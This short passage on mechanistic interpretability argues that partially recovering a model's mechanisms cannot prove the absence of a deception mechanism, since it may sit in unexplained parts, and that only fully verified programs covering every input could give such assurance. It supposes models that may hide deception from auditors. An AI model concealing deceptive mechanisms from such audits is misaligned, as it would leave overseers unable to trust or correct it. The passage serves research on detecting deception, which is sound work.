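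Partial recovery is much less useful for showing that a mechanism is absent than for showing that one is present. If researchers look for a mechanism for deception and don't find one, it could still be in the part of the model they haven't explained. Partial recovery therefore can't fulfil the older hope, which Nanda describes as reverse-engineering a model so completely that researchers could be sure it contained no deception. A verified program for one behaviour could provide assurance about that behaviour, but only if it covered every input and accounted for interference from the rest of the model.
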